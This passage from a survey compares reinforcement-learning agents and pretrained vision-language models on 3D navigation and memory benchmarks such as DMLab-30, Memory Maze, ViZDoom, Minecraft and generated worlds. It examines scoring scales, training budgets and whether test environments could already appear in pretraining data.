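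More realistic rendering does not always slow training much. In *HomeRobot* (2023), better lighting and surface materials in Habitat slowed training by only 3 per cent, from about 340 to 330 frames per second. *GS-Playground* (2026) combines Gaussian splatting with batched rendering, which should reduce the slowdown from splatting too.

A simulator may also need less visual realism if the robot can measure distance. Savva and colleagues trained agents in Gibson's buildings and tested them in Matterport's, and vice versa. Only agents with a depth sensor performed well in the other set of buildings. Depth images show the shape of a room but not its colours or lighting, so a simulator has less to reproduce accurately. Real sensors are noisy, however, and adding simulated noise to the depth images lowered the agents' scores.

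SPOC's agents learned by imitating shortest paths in ProcTHOR's generated houses, and then worked on real robots. These houses are computer graphics rather than scans of real places, so the result suggests that a great variety of places can partly make up for less realistic images. Unlike ViZDoom's mazes, the houses still have recognisable furniture and plausible rooms.

Kim and colleagues found that, across several robot-control policies, success at picking up objects in their simulated scenes had a correlation of 0.96 with success on real robots. They did not test whether the policies would have ranked the same with cruder graphics, and picking up an object requires little memory or navigation. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the ViZDoom scenarios, so their scores can support conclusions about memory and exploration in simulated mazes, but not predictions of how an agent would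 perform in a real home.

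## Whether agents strong on Atari and MuJoCo also do well in 3D

Testing whether success on Atari and MuJoCo carries over to first-person 3D worlds requires running the same algorithm on both. Several groups have done this, though rarely under matching conditions. Their agents usually score much lower relative to people in 3D than on the older suites, and two agents with similar scores on those suites can perform very differently in a maze.

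### IMPALA on 57 games and 30 DeepMind Lab tasks

Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained IMPALA, an actor-critic system, on Atari and on DMLab-30, a suite of 30 DeepMind Lab tasks. These tasks include searching mazes for objects or goals, following written instructions, playing laser tag against scripted opponents and taking tests in a simulated psychology laboratory. The main DMLab-30 agent used one network for all 30 tasks and was not told which task it was playing.

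The suite's standard measure is the mean capped human-normalised score:

(1/N) Σₜ min[1, (sₜ − rₜ) / (hₜ − rₜ)],

where N is the number of tasks and sₜ, rₜ and hₜ are the scores of the agent, a random agent and a human on task t. In the water maze, for example, the random agent scored 4.1, the human 54.0 and IMPALA 31.1, which gives 27.0 / 49.9 = 0.54. In a task about picking out a described object, IMPALA scored 593.1 and the human 389.5. The ratio is 1.52, but the cap reduces it to 1, so a large win in one task cannot make up for failures elsewhere. The usual Atari averages have no cap.

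The best IMPALA agent scored 49.4 per cent, compared with 23.8 per cent for A3C, an older actor-critic method. According to the task scores that Espeholt and colleagues published, IMPALA matched or beat the human in three of the 30 tasks, and all three involve language. In two of the psychology tests it did no better than the random agent. Beeching and colleagues later wrote, incorrectly, that IMPALA had reached human level in all 30 tasks, which would have given it a capped score of 100 per cent.

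The table groups the tasks by type and averages their capped scores.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Average capped score |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 4 | 82% |
| Exploring mazes for objects or goals | 8 | 72% |
| Natural-looking terrain | 3 | 50% |
| Rooms, including the water maze | 5 | 39% |
| Mazes with irreversible paths | 2 | 38% |
| Laser tag | 4 | 19% |
| Psychology laboratory | 4 | 19% |

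IMPALA explored mazes fairly well, but did less well in large ones. On a task where it had to find a goal repeatedly, it scored 94 per cent in the small version and 64 per cent in the large one.

Sharing one network between 30 tasks does not explain the low overall score. Espeholt and colleagues also trained a separate agent for each task, and these specialists averaged only 44.5 per cent and reached human level in one task. (They used settings chosen for the suite as a whole, so tuning each specialist separately might have helped.)

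Training a separate agent for each task helped a great deal on Atari, but not at all in 3D. The separate Atari agents averaged 957.6 per cent of the human tester's level, while one agent trained on all 57 games averaged 176.9 per cent. A few games with enormous scores can inflate these uncapped means. The shared Atari agent's median was 59.7 per cent, close to the median of about 53 per cent for the shared DMLab-30 agent's task scores. By this measure, IMPALA's shared agents fell about equally far short of people on both suites.

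The agents tested on the two suites differed slightly. The DMLab-30 agent had an LSTM, while the Atari agent took four stacked frames as input and had no recurrent memory.

Kapturowski et al., in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, used one network architecture and one set of training settings for both Atari and DMLab-30. Their agent, R2D2, a recurrent descendant of DQN, quadrupled the best previous score on Atari and exceeded human level in 52 of the 57 games, but only matched the best previous result on DMLab-30.

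The contrast is partly due to the scoring. Atari scores are uncapped, so a score can quadruple through further gains in games where agents already beat the tester. The maximum on DMLab-30 is 100 per cent, so no agent could have quadrupled IMPALA's 49.4 per cent. But R2D2, which greatly improved on earlier Atari results, did not set a new record on DMLab-30 even though it had plenty of room to improve there.

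### Two ways to store a maze

Dreamer is among the strongest agents on Atari, but it often forgets the layout of a large maze. Its world model carries information forward in a GRU. During training, the gradient passes back through every step and tends to shrink along the way, so it is hard for the network to learn to connect what the agent sees now with what it saw hundreds of steps ago.

Samsami, Zholus and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models*, replaced the GRU with a state-space model. Each layer of their agent, Recall to Imagine (R2I), updates its memory with a linear rule:

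xₙ = A xₙ₋₁ + B uₙ, yₙ = C xₙ + D uₙ.

Here x is the memory, u is the layer's input and y is its output. The input to the first layer combines a compressed version of the image with the agent's action. Training sets the matrices A, B, C and D, which then stay the same in every maze. Only x changes as the agent explores, so x has to store the maze's layout.

If x were a single number, A would determine how fast old information fades. After 1,000 steps, an observation keeps about 0.004 per cent of its weight if A = 0.99, and 37 per cent if A = 0.999. Models of this family start training with matrices chosen to preserve a long history. The linear rule also lets a computer process a whole recorded sequence in parallel, which makes R2I up to nine times as fast as DreamerV3.

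In a simple test where the first observation determines the correct final action, DreamerV3 could remember that observation for about 30 steps and R2I for about 100. Episodes in the largest Memory Maze last 4,000 steps, but the agent passes the same places repeatedly and can refresh its memory of them.

Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026), in *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, store the maze in the network's weights instead. Their method can be added to Dreamer, R2I or other agents with a world model. At the start of each test episode, it copies the trained agent and creates an empty buffer for the new maze. After every step, it saves the latest observation and draws a batch of recorded sequences, half from this episode and half from old training episodes. It trains the world model to predict these sequences better, then trains the actor and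 critic on short imagined sequences from the updated model. The layers that process images stay fixed. It discards the copy when the episode ends.

The agent trains on the test maze, so this is not strictly zero-shot generalisation. But every episode starts from the original weights, which means the agent has no information about a maze before entering it. The weight changes serve the same function as a hidden state in other agents.

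The method is slow. With R2I in the largest maze, an episode representing about 17 minutes of play takes 39 minutes to compute.

### Memory Maze scores against the human player

In Memory Maze, the agent scores a point each time it reaches the object that matches the colour it has been shown. The table gives results from Burchi and colleagues, including those for TWISTER, a Dreamer-style agent that uses a transformer as its world model. "TTL" stands for test-time learning.

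| Agent | Training steps | 9 × 9 | 11 × 11 | 13 × 13 | 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human player | – | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| IMPALA | 400 million | 26.5 | 35.0 | 36.5 | 27.5 |
| DreamerV3 | 100 million | 32.7 | 33.0 | 22.1 | 6.0 |
| DreamerV3 with TTL | 100 million | 32.5 | 37.8 | 32.5 | 7.9 |
| TWISTER | 100 million | 28.2 | 33.5 | 29.7 | 23.1 |
| TWISTER with TTL | 100 million | 30.6 | 42.1 | 42.3 | 31.5 |
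| R2I | 100 million | 32.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 20.3 |
| R2I with TTL | 100 million | 32.3 | 47.8 | 53.0 | 29.3 |
| R2I | 400 million | 33.7 | 52.3 | 60.1 | 42.0 |
| R2I with TTL | 400 million | 33.8 | 52.4 | 63.0 | 54.1 |

After 400 million steps, R2I beat the human player in the three smaller mazes and reached 62 per cent of the human score in the largest. Test-time learning raised this to 80 per cent, the best published result. Samsami and colleagues call R2I's performance in Memory Maze superhuman, but this is true for only three of the four sizes. The human score is one person's average over ten episodes, so R2I's lead of 4.6 points in the 13 × 13 maze does not show that it would beat most people.

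The benefit of test-time learning grew as R2I saw more of the maze. By the end of an episode in the largest maze, the agent was collecting rewards about 54 per cent faster than without test-time learning. We would expect this if the weight changes were storing the layout.

Burchi and colleagues also tested DreamerV3 with and without test-time learning on Atari 100K and on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, using camera images. Adding test-time learning barely changed the results on these older suites.

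| | Atari 100K, mean | Atari 100K, median | Control Suite, mean | Memory Maze, 13 × 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 109.5% | 44.3% | 776.2 | 22.1 |
| DreamerV3 with TTL | 111.1% | 46.1% | 788.2 | 32.5 |
| Relative gain | 1.5% | 4% | 1.5% | 47% |

R2I shows the same pattern. Samsami and colleagues found that it performed about as well as DreamerV3 on Atari 100K and the Control Suite. But in Memory Maze, after 100 million training steps each, R2I scored twice as high as DreamerV3 in the 13 × 13 maze and more than three times as high in the 15 × 15 maze.

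### The same kind of maze seen from above

A low score in a 3D maze could come from poor memory or from trouble interpreting the images. To study memory with less computation, Burchi and colleagues built Memory Maze 2D, which has the same four sizes, episode lengths and numbers of objects as the 3D version. The agent sees a 3 × 3 grid of cells from above, centred on itself and surrounded by a border in the target colour. It moves one cell at a time in four directions. This removes perspective and changes of viewing angle, but most of the maze remains hidden.

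In the largest 2D maze, the human player scored 201.0, R2I 171.6, R2I with test-time learning 244.3 and the oracle 311.4. Trips take fewer steps in 2D, so raw scores from the 2D and 3D versions are not comparable. The next table therefore gives each score in the 15 × 15 maze as a share of the oracle's score in the same version. All agents trained for 100 million steps.

| | 2D | 2D with TTL | 3D | 3D with TTL |
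|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human player | 65% | – | 77% | – |
| DreamerV3 | 15% | 59% | 7% | 9% |
| TWISTER | 23% | 77% | 26% | 36% |
| R2I | 55% | 78% | 23% | 33% |

DreamerV3 did badly even without 3D images, so vision cannot be its only problem. In 2D, a better way to store the maze raised its score from 15 to 59 per cent of the oracle's. Extra computation does not explain this gain, because the agent's raw score hardly moved, from 46.2 to 47.0, when it did the same amount of test-time training on old mazes only. Burchi and colleagues also removed parts of the training objective. The method worked just as well without reward prediction, but all three agents collapsed when they stopped learning to predict the next observation's representation. The useful information was therefore mostly about how one view of the maze leads to another.

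In 3D, the same addition raised DreamerV3's score only from 7 to 9 per cent. The first-person version must contain another obstacle that better storage does not remove.

That obstacle is probably not basic image recognition. In the 9 × 9 maze, DreamerV3 reached 94 per cent of the oracle's score in 3D and 88 per cent in 2D, so it could recognise walls and coloured objects from a first-person view. A large 3D maze is harder because the agent has to recognise a familiar place from a new angle, among many similar places, before it can use what it has stored, whereas in 2D a cell always looks the same.

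We still cannot cleanly separate the difficulty of vision from that of memory, because the two versions differ in other ways. The oracle needs about 13 steps per object in the largest 2D maze and 46 in the 3D one, so an agent in 3D has to remember information for more steps and receives fewer rewards to learn from. But a player in 3D can see across a room, rather than only one cell away as in 2D. This may be why the human player did worse in 2D relative to the oracle. A cleaner test would keep the 3D maze and its controls and replace only the image, for example with a list of the visible walls and objects and their distances.

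Relative to the oracle, TWISTER without test-time learning did slightly better in 3D than in 2D. This is further evidence against treating 2D tasks as simply easier versions of 3D ones.

### Recurrent PPO in JAXenstein

PPO is a standard method on both Atari and MuJoCo. Tao and Konidaris added a GRU to it and trained it in several of JAXenstein's first-person mazes, with five runs per setting. They also tried two exploration bonuses, which give the agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

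Random network distillation trains one network to imitate the outputs of a fixed network with random weights. The imitation is poor on images the agent has rarely seen, and the agent receives the size of the error as a bonus reward. The intrinsic curiosity module instead rewards the agent when it fails to predict the result of its own action.

In JAXenstein's simplest maze, with one start and one goal, PPO learned the task only with a bonus. In the smallest maze copied from DeepMind Lab, PPO did poorly with either bonus and without one. Tao and Konidaris conclude that first-person tasks need better memory and better exploration methods.

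The evidence for exploration is stronger than the evidence for memory. The goal in that DeepMind Lab maze never moves, so the agent does not need to remember where it is from earlier in the episode. The experiment also does not include an agent that is given its position or a map, so we can't tell how much a perfect memory would have helped.

IMPALA, a recurrent agent without a world model, came close to the human score in DMLab-30's small goal-finding maze. It trained on a very large amount of experience, gathered by 150 copies of the agent in parallel. JAXenstein's result is about PPO with one memory design and particular training settings, so it does not show that all recurrent agents without a world model are unable to handle 3D mazes.

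### Unequal budgets, settings and scales

The comparisons so far hold the name of the algorithm constant, but not much else. Burchi and colleagues list what DreamerV3 received on each suite:

| Suite | Experience per task | Network size | Training time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 100K | 400,000 frames | 17.9 million weights | 0.35 days |
| Control Suite | 1 million steps | 17.9 million weights | 0.8 days |
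| Memory Maze 2D | 100 million steps | 8.7 million weights | 8 days |
| Memory Maze | 100 million steps | 200.7 million weights | 13.5 days |

DreamerV3 had at least 100 times as much experience in Memory Maze as on the older suites, and a network 11 times as large, so a smaller budget does not explain its low scores in large mazes. R2I did better with a network less than half the size of DreamerV3's, so network size alone was not what limited DreamerV3.

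Increasing training from 100 million to 400 million steps raised R2I's score in the largest maze from 20.3 to 42.0, a bigger gain than test-time learning gave at either budget. DreamerV3 and TWISTER have no 400-million-step results in the same comparison, so we don't know how far R2I would lead them after equal training. Training budgets affect Atari results too, and whether DreamerV3 counts as strong on Atari depends on which result we use. Its median was 44 per cent of the tester's level on the 26 games of Atari 100K, but more than eight times the tester's level in the 57-game comparison after 200 million frames.

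Researchers also adjust an agent to each suite. Samsami and colleagues kept R2I's world-model settings fixed but changed which parts of the model's state the policy could read. On Atari, the policy read the model's output y. In Memory Maze, it also read the underlying memory x, because leaving x out could make learning fail in tasks that depend on memory. Using one setting for every suite might have lowered the score on at least one of them.

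Two versions of the same agent can also score differently. Burchi and colleagues report a mean of 109.5 per cent for DreamerV3 on Atari 100K, while *NASDAQ*, the 2026 paper on the learning agent of that name, gives 125 per cent. The difference is about ten times the gain from test-time learning on the same benchmark, so comparisons are reliable only if one team ran both agents in the same way.

The hardest part of comparing results across these benchmarks is that their scales differ. Atari scores have no upper limit, Control Suite scores stop at 1,000, and Memory Maze scores are counts of objects. DreamerV3 scores 776 on the Control Suite, which is 78 per cent of the maximum, and 6.0 objects in the largest maze, which is 7 per cent of the oracle's total. These percentages show how much room for improvement remains on each suite, but not how much harder one suite is than the other.

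Comparing two agents within each suite avoids most of this problem. If R2I and DreamerV3 score about the same on the Control Suite but far apart in the mazes, the exact value of a point on the Control Suite does not matter.

### The case against relying on 3D

*POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023) argues that memory research has relied too much on first-person navigation. It objects that some popular 3D benchmarks take weeks of training on a GPU, and that navigation covers only one kind of partial observability. A doctor diagnosing a disease or a teacher judging what a pupil knows also has to act on incomplete information, but neither task involves navigation.

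Morad and colleagues also doubt that navigation needs much memory. An agent that just follows a wall can get stuck in a loop, but trained policies usually act with some randomness, which eventually gets the agent out. They cite a mathematical result that an agent can explore even mazes with loops while storing no more than two past locations.

Their alternative, POPGym, has 15 small tasks, including card games, Battleship, control problems with hidden readings and two kinds of flat maze. Many of the agents finish learning within two hours on one consumer GPU. The researchers trained PPO with 13 different networks in more than 1,700 runs. On a scale from −1 to 1, the GRU had the highest average score at 0.349, and a plain network without memory averaged 0.067. But the network without memory scored highest in almost all the maze tasks.

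The objection about compute has become stronger in one respect. Training R2I for 400 million steps on a single Memory Maze size took 28 days on two GPUs, while DreamerV3 could train on all 26 Atari 100K games in about nine days on one. But much of this training time comes from the simulator rather than from 3D itself. One copy of Memory Maze takes about 90 milliseconds per step at the largest size, while ViZDoom and JAXenstein are far faster.

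The wall-following argument applies well to tasks that end when the agent finds an exit, such as Labyrinth, but less to Memory Maze, where the agent must return to the same few objects many times. A wall-follower could explore the whole maze with almost no memory and would eventually find each object, but it could not remember how to go straight back to one, so its tenth search would take as long as its first. In the largest maze, DreamerV3 needed an average of 667 steps per object, compared with 74 for the best version of R2I and 59 for the human player.

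The memoryless network's success in POPGym's mazes may also reflect how the other agents were trained more than the mazes themselves. Memory also seemed of little use in Battleship, and Morad and colleagues ask whether PPO was the cause, since they tested no other learning algorithm. Later results from R2I support this suspicion. In Concentration, a card-matching game where POPGym's memory models had failed to beat the memoryless network, R2I learned a better policy that did use memory.

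R2I improved on earlier agents both in POPGym's card tasks and in 3D mazes, which suggests that researchers can use small tasks to identify a useful memory design with a fraction of the compute. Small tasks are less reliable for choosing between good designs. R2I outscored TWISTER by 171.6 to 72.0 in the largest 2D maze, but in the largest 3D maze, after the same number of training steps, TWISTER led by 23.1 to 20.3.

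## Testing agents that were pretrained on games and internet data

An agent trained from scratch learns only from its simulator, so any maze left out of training is new to it. A vision-language model, which takes text and images as input and outputs text, has already been trained on a large part of the internet before anyone connects it to a game. Players have published maps, walkthroughs and videos of Doom and Minecraft for years, and some of that material is probably in the model's training data. The pretraining data may therefore include a maze that was left out of reinforcement learning.

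Some of this knowledge doesn't invalidate a test. A model that has read that stone needs a pickaxe is like a person who has read the manual, but one that has memorised the exit's location on a published map already has the answer. Minecraft generates its terrain from a random seed, so a model can learn every recipe from a guide but not where to find the nearest coal in a new world. A Minecraft test can therefore measure how well such a model explores, but not whether it can discover unfamiliar rules.

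Researchers have tried to keep test environments unseen by holding out whole games from training, generating new configurations, or using a generative model to create the world.

### SIMA 2 in games left out of its training

In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) trained a version of Gemini to play 3D games from the screen image, using a keyboard and mouse. The agent learned first by imitating recordings of people following instructions, then by reinforcement learning, with a reward for completing an instruction. It trained on seven commercial games and three research environments.

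The team left Minecraft and ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, out of SIMA 2's training for its main test of generalisation. The Minecraft test used 50 types of mining, crafting and combat task from the MineDojo benchmark, each in 15 configurations. The team expected Gemini to have learned a lot about Minecraft in pretraining and wanted to see whether SIMA 2 could use that knowledge. It chose ASKA because the game was recent, but ASKA had been available for about 18 months when the paper came out, so Gemini's training data may have included guides to it too.

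SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of the 50 Minecraft task categories. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, which learned language from scratch, completed tasks in only two (harvesting dirt and fighting a spider). SIMA 2's overall success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both games.

To set a human baseline, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played these two. They got written instructions on the controls and basic rules, and only their first attempts counted. They succeeded about 19 per cent of the time on 16 Minecraft tasks and 32 per cent of the time on 25 ASKA tasks. The 26 out of 50 is not comparable with the 19 per cent, because an agent can complete a type of task in some configurations and fail in others.

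The SIMA Team concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a first-time player, which is a low standard. The team also warns against reading much into the comparison, since people more often ran out of time and the agent more often explored badly. People learned each game's rules and layout within two or three tasks, so the team had to rely on first-attempt scores, which don't measure this ability to learn quickly.

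Pretraining alone was not enough for the Gemini models to play the games well. Without any game training, Gemini Flash-Lite, the small model underlying SIMA 2, succeeded in 3.2 per cent of tasks across the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro succeeded in 7.0 per cent.

SIMA 2 could also keep learning in ASKA. A Gemini model rated videos of its attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on the rated attempts. At first, the agent reached the pass mark of 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds, it passed all of them, and its average rating exceeded that of experienced human players. But by then it had trained on ASKA, so the later ratings do not measure zero-shot generalisation.

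### General models in Minecraft, Unreal Engine games and Doom

The low scores for Gemini without game training no longer represent the best general models. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three much newer models on OpenHA, another set of Minecraft tasks, with three trials per task, and compared them with two agents trained specifically on games. Game-TARS learned from roughly 22,000 hours of play, mostly by people. Script2Play, the paper's own agent, is a small vision-language model that learned from 150 hours of play by scripted teachers in Minecraft and Roblox. The figures are success rates in per cent.

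| Agent | Mining and similar | Crafting menus | Combat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 80.7 | 96.0 | 71.4 | 82.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.7 | 84.9 | 69.4 | 74.3 |
| Script2Play | 63.9 | 66.4 | 78.6 | 69.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.9 | 80.6 | 53.1 | 68.9 |
| Game-TARS | 72.0 | 55.4 | 66.1 | 64.5 |

OpenHA's tasks differ from the SIMA Team's, so the rise from 7 to 83 per cent does not directly measure progress. The result does show that a general model can now control a game character well without an extra round of game training. It does not establish that the model could do so in an unfamiliar game, because Minecraft is among the best-documented games in the world. A third of the average score also comes from moving items in menus, which involves no navigation. OpenHA gives no human score for these tasks.

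Script2Play had trained in Minecraft, though not in the test worlds. Liu and colleagues also tested it on five games that were entirely new to it, taken from *OmniGameArena* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026). Lin and colleagues built all their games from scratch in the Unreal Engine so that no walkthroughs would exist. To check for overlap with pretraining, they showed screenshots to a model and asked it to name the game. The model recognised none of the new games, but it recognised two-thirds of the games in one older benchmark and all of those in two others. It could still describe the rules of half the new games, perhaps because they resemble familiar ones.

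A screenshot test can show that a model knows a game, but if the model fails to name the game, that is weaker evidence that the game was absent from its training data. Even a new game is only guaranteed to be unseen until it becomes public, because the next generation of models may train on recordings of it.

The table shows average scores on the five games, where 1 is the maximum. Script2Play played each game five times.

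| Game | Script2Play | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle course | 0.374 | 0.165 | 0.133 |
| Staying on a hazardous platform | 0.436 | 0.230 | 0.416 |
| Shooting monsters | 0.972 | 0.710 | 0.464 |
| Completing tasks to escape | 0.420 | 0.660 | 0.720 |
| Finding hidden triggers | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.580 |
| Mean | 0.640 | 0.473 | 0.463 |

The trigger game sounds like a test of exploration and memory, because the agent has to search a whole map. But Script2Play sees only the current frame and has no memory, and it found every trigger in every episode. By the standard for memory tests, this game does not need memory. (It is also in third person, as the player sees the character from outside.)

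An agent may have practised the skills a game needs even if it never trained on that game. Liu and colleagues trained further versions of their agent on different combinations of shooting, obstacle-course and dodging games. Every version trained without shooting games scored zero at shooting monsters, while the version trained only on shooting games scored 0.722. The main agent's training mixture covered all three skills, and the researchers chose it partly by surveying the tasks in public benchmarks. Its scores therefore show that it can use practised skills in new surroundings, but not that it can learn a new kind of game.

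Liu and colleagues also tested Script2Play in ViZDoom, again without training it there. The scores are average rewards over 50 episodes per map. In the two "Battle" maps, the agent moves around looking for enemies, health and ammunition. In the two "Defend" maps, it stays in one spot and shoots. The general models in this comparison are from 2025.

| Agent | Mean | Defend the Line | Defend the Center | Battle 1 | Battle 2 |
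|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game-TARS | 14.54 | 15.24 | 14.00 | 18.87 | 10.04 |
| Script2Play | 12.92 | 22.94 | 7.66 | 17.00 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5 | 11.32 | 10.24 | 13.46 | 12.59 | 8.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.52 | 15.24 | 5.27 | 7.51 | 10.04 |
| o4-mini | 9.06 | 10.24 | 11.39 | 7.85 | 6.74 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.67 | 10.24 | 5.56 | 7.34 | 7.52 |

Script2Play has the best score in Defend the Line and the worst in Battle 2. Liu and colleagues attribute its trouble on the Battle maps partly to its lack of memory, since it cannot keep track of where it has searched or seen supplies.

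Small differences in this table deserve little weight. Three models have exactly the same average in Defend the Line, and Game-TARS and Gemini 2.5 Pro have identical scores on two maps. Scores over 50 episodes are very unlikely to match like this by chance, so either the models behaved the same way or the figures contain an error.

### Freshly generated mazes

A maze generated on the day of the test cannot have appeared in anyone's training data, which is a stronger guarantee than a held-out game offers. However, only the layout is guaranteed to be new. The model may have seen thousands of similar mazes, and its score can depend heavily on how the researchers present the new one.

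Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, generated 50 mazes at each of five sizes, using a depth-first search and then opening extra walls, much as in the ViZDoom scenarios. They gave language models the whole maze as text, either as a list of connected cells or as a grid of characters with "#" for a wall. When told to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86 per cent of the 5 × 5 mazes from the list but only 34 per cent from the grid.

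The mazes were equally new in both forms, so memorised layouts can't explain the 52-point gap, which is also far too large to come from the choice of 50 mazes. Both scores may be too low, because an answer had to match one stored solution exactly and mazes with loops can have several good routes. The model also sees the whole maze at once, so the test measures planning on a map without exploration or memory.

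*AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (Potapov, 2026) tests language models in mazes without showing them the map. The model is told only the size of the grid, its starting cell and, after each move, a sentence of feedback, such as that a wall blocks the way. It has to find a key, use it to open a treasure chest, and leave through the only exit. Some mazes add rivers that carry the model along and pits that teleport it, so it can lose track of its position. Each success rate in the table is the percentage of 100 attempts by a language model that succeeded.

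| Maze | Steps allowed | Random walk | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 70 | 24.3 | 65 | 79 |
| 4 × 4 | 160 | 9.2 | 8 | 39 |
| 4 × 3, rivers and pits | 100 | 20.6 | 25 | 27 |
| 5 × 4, rivers and pits | 200 | 3.2 | 3 | 1 |

On the 5 × 4 mazes, these light models did no better than an agent moving at random. Stronger models succeeded more often, at about 30 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 40 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When they had to write notes before each move, the rates rose to 60 and 70 per cent. All four figures come from only a few runs. Potapov considers the step limits generous for people but did not test human players on these mazes.

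Both versions of the agent could read the full history of moves and replies, so memory does not explain the improvement. The notes contained no new observations, but writing them gave the model an extra turn to work out what the history implied, such as which cells it had not visited yet. By contrast, a recurrent agent in a ViZDoom maze can never reread an observation that its hidden state failed to keep.

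Neither of these maze tests uses images. An older benchmark by Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2024), *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, comes closer to first-person navigation. The model watches a video walk through a 3D environment and then has to retrace the route, or find a shortcut when the video took a detour. The score for each attempt is

S × l / max(p, l),

where S is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, l is the length of the shortest path and p is the length of the path taken. An agent that reaches a goal 20 metres away after walking 40 metres scores 0.5.

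The researchers presented the same environments as first-person images, as small overhead maps centred on the agent, and as text, which makes it possible to distinguish difficulty with the first-person view from difficulty with spatial reasoning in general. On several key tasks, the multimodal models of 2024 performed near chance even with the overhead view, so perspective was not their only difficulty. Those models are several generations old, and their scores are not evidence about current ones. The ten layouts are fixed and partly based on published animal experiments, so unlike newly generated mazes, they are not guaranteed to be new to a pretrained model.

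### Worlds produced by a generative model

A generative world model creates each frame of a video in response to the player's actions. It works on the same principle as the model inside Dreamer, but it can produce a new place from a written description. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) introduced a Google DeepMind system that does this at 24 frames per second.

SIMA 2 had trained only in games and research environments, yet it could walk to named objects in photorealistic streets and landscapes generated by Genie 3. The SIMA Team presents these runs as examples and reports no success rate. The team then let the agent practise in generated urban scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and tested it in natural ones. A Gemini model rated the agent, as in ASKA, and its ratings improved on most of the natural tasks.

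No walkthrough can have been published for a world generated at the start of a test, but its contents may still be familiar to the agent, because the generator also learned from existing images and videos. Genie 4, announced in October (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026), uses Gemini models to help build and maintain its worlds. A test of a Gemini agent in such a world may therefore favour the kinds of scene and event that both the agent and the generator have learned to expect.

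The larger problem is that a generated world may change while the agent is looking away. ViZDoom stores every wall, whether or not the agent is looking at it, but a world model has to regenerate a room when the agent turns back towards it. Willison (2024) noted that in Oasis, an early generated imitation of Minecraft, looking straight up at the sky or down at the ground replaced the whole world with a new one.

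Genie 3 can recall what a place looked like about a minute earlier. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, objects and details can still drift, more noticeably when the player moves around a scene, and continuous interaction is limited to about a minute. One Labyrinth episode in ViZDoom is roughly that long, while a Memory Maze episode lasts about four minutes in the smallest maze and about 17 in the largest.

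An agent's memory is less valuable when the world doesn't reliably keep objects in place. If an object has a 90 per cent chance of still being in place each time the agent leaves and comes back, the chance that it has stayed put through ten returns is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. An agent with perfect memory would then often walk to the wrong place, and its score would fall towards that of an agent that only searches. *WorldMemBench* (2026) reports this pattern of decline across nine video world models, with memory getting worse at each successive return.

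In *SceneMemBench*, Si, Lyu and colleagues (2026) separated forgetting from other errors. In one test, they gave each model all but the last part of a recording of a real Unreal Engine scene and had it generate the rest. For example, the recording might show the first 270 degrees of a full turn, and the model had to generate the remaining 90, returning to the opening view. In another test, the camera moved from one place to another and then turned back, so the model had to show familiar objects from a new angle.

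The new angle was generally harder, which matters for navigation because an agent returning along a corridor sees everything from the other side. Models could also perform quite differently when they had to generate the whole journey themselves, which was the only way Si and colleagues could test Genie 3.

Movement can be unreliable too. *WorldRoamBench* (2026) notes that current models overshoot or undershoot movement commands, so a camera sent out and back may not return to its starting view. An agent that tracks its position by counting its own moves would then get lost even if it counted them correctly.

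Two agents can't easily play the same generated test either. They may start from the same image, but once they move differently, the model generates different rooms for them. In ViZDoom, every agent can play the same 64 mazes, and the simulator records exactly when one reaches the exit. A generated world has no such record, so the SIMA Team needed another model to judge success.

Letting a language model write the game's program avoids most of these problems. Liu and colleagues made 41 Roblox games for training this way. A coding agent wrote each game, along with a generator for new scenes, a scripted expert and a program that checks success. The expert had to succeed in at least 95 per cent of preliminary tests, while agents that stood still, walked forward or pressed random keys had to fail almost every time. Games made this way could also serve as tests, because the world is new and the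 engine stores its state. Only the particular program and levels would be guaranteed to be new, as the coding agent may still reproduce familiar kinds of game.

### Comparing these scores with agents trained from scratch

Pretrained agents and agents trained from scratch rarely face the same task, even in the same simulator. SIMA 2 receives 1280 × 720 images, which have about 129 times as many pixels as the 112 × 64 images used by Beeching and colleagues' ViZDoom agent, so it can see distant objects that would be a blur to the ViZDoom agent. But it has to operate 96 keys and a mouse, while an agent trained from scratch usually chooses from a short list of moves. Script2Play fixes its actions for 200 milliseconds at a time, or seven Doom frames, compared with four frames for the ViZDoom agent.

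Researchers tell pretrained agents in words what to do, whereas the ViZDoom agent has to discover its goal through millions of rewards. Instructions can save a great deal of training but may omit part of the task. On the Battle maps, Script2Play's instruction was only to kill enemies, although a good score also requires collecting health and ammunition. An agent trained on the map's rewards could have learned this.

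Large models can take seconds to choose an action, so many tests pause the game until the model responds. The OmniGameArena scores above come from a paused version. Pausing is reasonable for a test of planning, but it removes much of the difficulty from dodging or shooting. ViZDoom can also wait for a small agent, though a small network needs only a fraction of a second. The SIMA Team built its agent on Flash-Lite because a larger model would have been too slow. It also kept the agent's context short for speed, which limits how much the agent can remember.

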